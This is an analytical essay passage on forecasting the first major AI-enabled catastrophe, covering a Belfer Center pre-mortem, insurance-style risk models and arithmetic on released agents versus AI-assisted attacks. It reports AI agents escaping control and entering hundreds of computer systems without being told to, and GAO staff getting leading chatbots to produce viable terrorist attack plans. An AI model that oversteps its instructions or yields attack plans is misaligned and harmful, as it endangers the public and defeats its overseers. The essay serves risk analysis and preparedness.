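The most relevant recent work examines how a catastrophe would happen, which is easier to study than how likely it is. On 15 October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that something has already gone wrong and work out what led to it. Casper and his co-authors look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a major attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. They end with two hypothetical scenarios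 and nine falsifiable predictions.

Casper described the reasoning in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). According to the interview, the group's threshold for a major attack is essentially the one in SB 53. Casper thinks the first such attack will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since companies and government institutes already watch for these risks. He also thinks the attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

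Casper's prediction about models is less bold than it sounds, because it excludes little besides closed models with good safeguards. It would still be wrong if the first major attacker turned out to have jailbroken one of the best-protected services, and that would weaken the case for concentrating on weak safeguards and open weights.

Casper's prediction about the means of attack is more doubtful. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire experts in terrorism. Attackers with guns and bombs have often killed more than 50 people at a time without any new technology. An attacker who used AI to plan a bombing could pass the threshold first, but that would refute the prediction only if people counted it as an AI-enabled attack.

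The pre-mortem covers terrorism in which AI plays an important part, as either an adviser or an agent. Its thresholds and its focus on small actors fit the released-agent scenario well. But a correct prediction about the first attack would not necessarily be evidence about released agents, because the AI might have been only an adviser.

### Putting a price on something that has never happened

Insurers regularly have to estimate losses from events with no precedent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers what they would lose if a radioactive bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday. No such bomb has ever gone off there, but insurers can answer because the question is specific enough for them to look up which buildings and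 workers they cover nearby.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. A forecast based only on the historical record leaves out the last two kinds. The researchers call this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a bigger one.

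Their remedy has three steps. One team writes detailed stories about how a disaster could unfold, including what causes each event and what might have prevented it. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each story. Finally, decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new stories. Separating the writers from the underwriters matters because a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. Detail can also make people less worried, because spelling out every step may reveal one that is very unlikely to work.

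The mathematics is an extension of the formula above. Carpenter and his co-authors start with a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. If disasters arrive at a rate of ns per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − exp(−nsT), as before. Adding Z makes it possible to compare common small disasters with rare large ones.

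Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 attempts a year. If 1 in 10,000 kills 100 people, the expected toll is one death a year. If 1 in a million kills ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. The rarer outcome adds a thousand times as many expected deaths, although nobody would expect to see it in their lifetime. This is why people who care mainly about expected deaths give so much attention to a global catastrophe. The weak point in their case is that no underwriter can tell a probability of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

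*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026), whose author also led the work on *Dark Speculation*, proposes that the federal government run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would suit some parts of the released-agent scenario better than others. An insurer could probably put a price on an agent that shuts down one large manufacturer for a month, since something similar happened to Jaguar Land Rover. The cost of an engineered epidemic could also be estimated from COVID-19. Both cases would still lack a figure for s, and experience with property and bombs doesn't help much with that. The exercise would still be useful if it made people write down which step they think is hardest, because others could then test that step.

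### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

No released agent has caused large-scale harm in the three years and eight months since ChaosGPT appeared in April 2023. If such catastrophes happened at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years would be exp(−rt). Over this period, that chance falls below 5 per cent only if r is above about 0.8. The absence of catastrophes so far is therefore good evidence against a rate of one a year or more, but poor evidence against a rate of one every ten years.

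Even this overstates the evidence from the period, since for most of it no agent was good enough to do serious damage. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by several months, and nobody published weights with abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview until the autumn of 2026. Counting from September leaves about three months. If catastrophes happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in three months would still be 78 per cent.

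A record of failed attempts would be more informative than a period without a catastrophe. If N independent attempts have all failed, s is probably below about 3/N, so 300 failures would suggest a success rate under 1 per cent. But there is no public list of serious attempts, and there may have been none. If so, the absence of a catastrophe is evidence that n is small, but almost no evidence about s.

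Smaller incidents are a better guide to how often large ones are likely to happen. Criminals have used AI agents to break into a great many organisations in 2026, and no known case has cost close to $1 billion. This suggests that very few ordinary intrusions turn into disasters. It is weaker evidence about someone who wants to do damage, because most of these criminals had no reason to destroy the systems they broke into.

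In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson 2026), a critic of technology scares argues that warnings of high-tech doom in the late 1990s helped to distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamic extremist terrorism, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes many of the anticipated threats as hypothetical.

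The failure of earlier forecasts is a fair reason to start with a low estimate. But they failed partly because few people had both the skill and the wish to do serious damage, and an agent could supply the skill. Lawson's point about distraction is stronger, because money spent preparing for a released agent can't be spent on stopping a gunman.

### Which is likely to come first

Two other kinds of AI disaster resemble this one closely enough that whoever first reports the event might confuse them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts crises partly by whether somebody intends the outcome and whether a person has to approve the decisive action or the AI carries it out alone. These two criteria separate the three cases well. With a released agent, somebody intends the harm and the AI acts alone. In an AI-assisted attack, somebody intends the harm but a person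 acts. When a criminal's agent does more damage than its owner wanted, the AI acts alone and nobody intended a catastrophe.

AI-assisted attacks below the threshold are already happening, and evidence of them is growing. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer Center pre-mortem, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said that they had begun using AI years ago, and Juelich reports that the group now uses it in combat and daily operations. She also describes a November 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Its staff got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* discusses a smaller case, that of a teenager arrested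 in Montreal in August, who police allege used AI in the possible planning of a school attack.

Boko Haram has killed more than 50 people in a single attack many times, so an AI-assisted attack may already have passed the lower threshold. It would be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because the group was just as deadly before it had AI. The group is also far too large to count as a small actor. For one person or a few, an AI-assisted attack still looks like the most likely way to kill more than 50 people, because a human does the physical work. Agents can't do that work themselves and can't easily get strangers to do it.

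If the harm is measured in money, the criminal's agent is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Robert Morris did not mean his worm to disable a tenth of the internet, and NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine. The agents that escaped control in 2026 were not criminals' agents, but they show how readily an agent can exceed its instructions. According to Pazzanese, agents built by four leading AI companies got into hundreds of American and Australian computer systems that year without being told to, and some of those systems belonged to governments.

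Criminals also make far more attempts. When several kinds of disaster each occur at random, the chance that a given kind comes first is its yearly rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals' agents carry out 10,000 intrusions a year and that 1 in 100,000 gets out of control and costs over $1 billion, a rate of 0.1 a year. Suppose also that 20 people a year release an agent meant to cause destruction and that 1 in 1,000 succeeds, a rate of 0.02. The probability that the criminal accident comes first would then be 0.1/0.12, or 83 per cent, even though each deliberate attempt is 100 times as likely to cause a disaster.

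The order could change if agents became so capable that the purpose of an attack mattered more than the number of attacks. It could also change if criminals grew more careful. They have a reason to, since an attack that cripples a country's hospitals or banks draws much more police attention than a quiet theft.

If an agent wiped thousands of company computers, investigators might not know at first whether its owner intended the damage or had written a careless instruction about deleting evidence, because the traces would be similar. To tell the difference, they would need the original instruction, which might exist only on the owner's machine.
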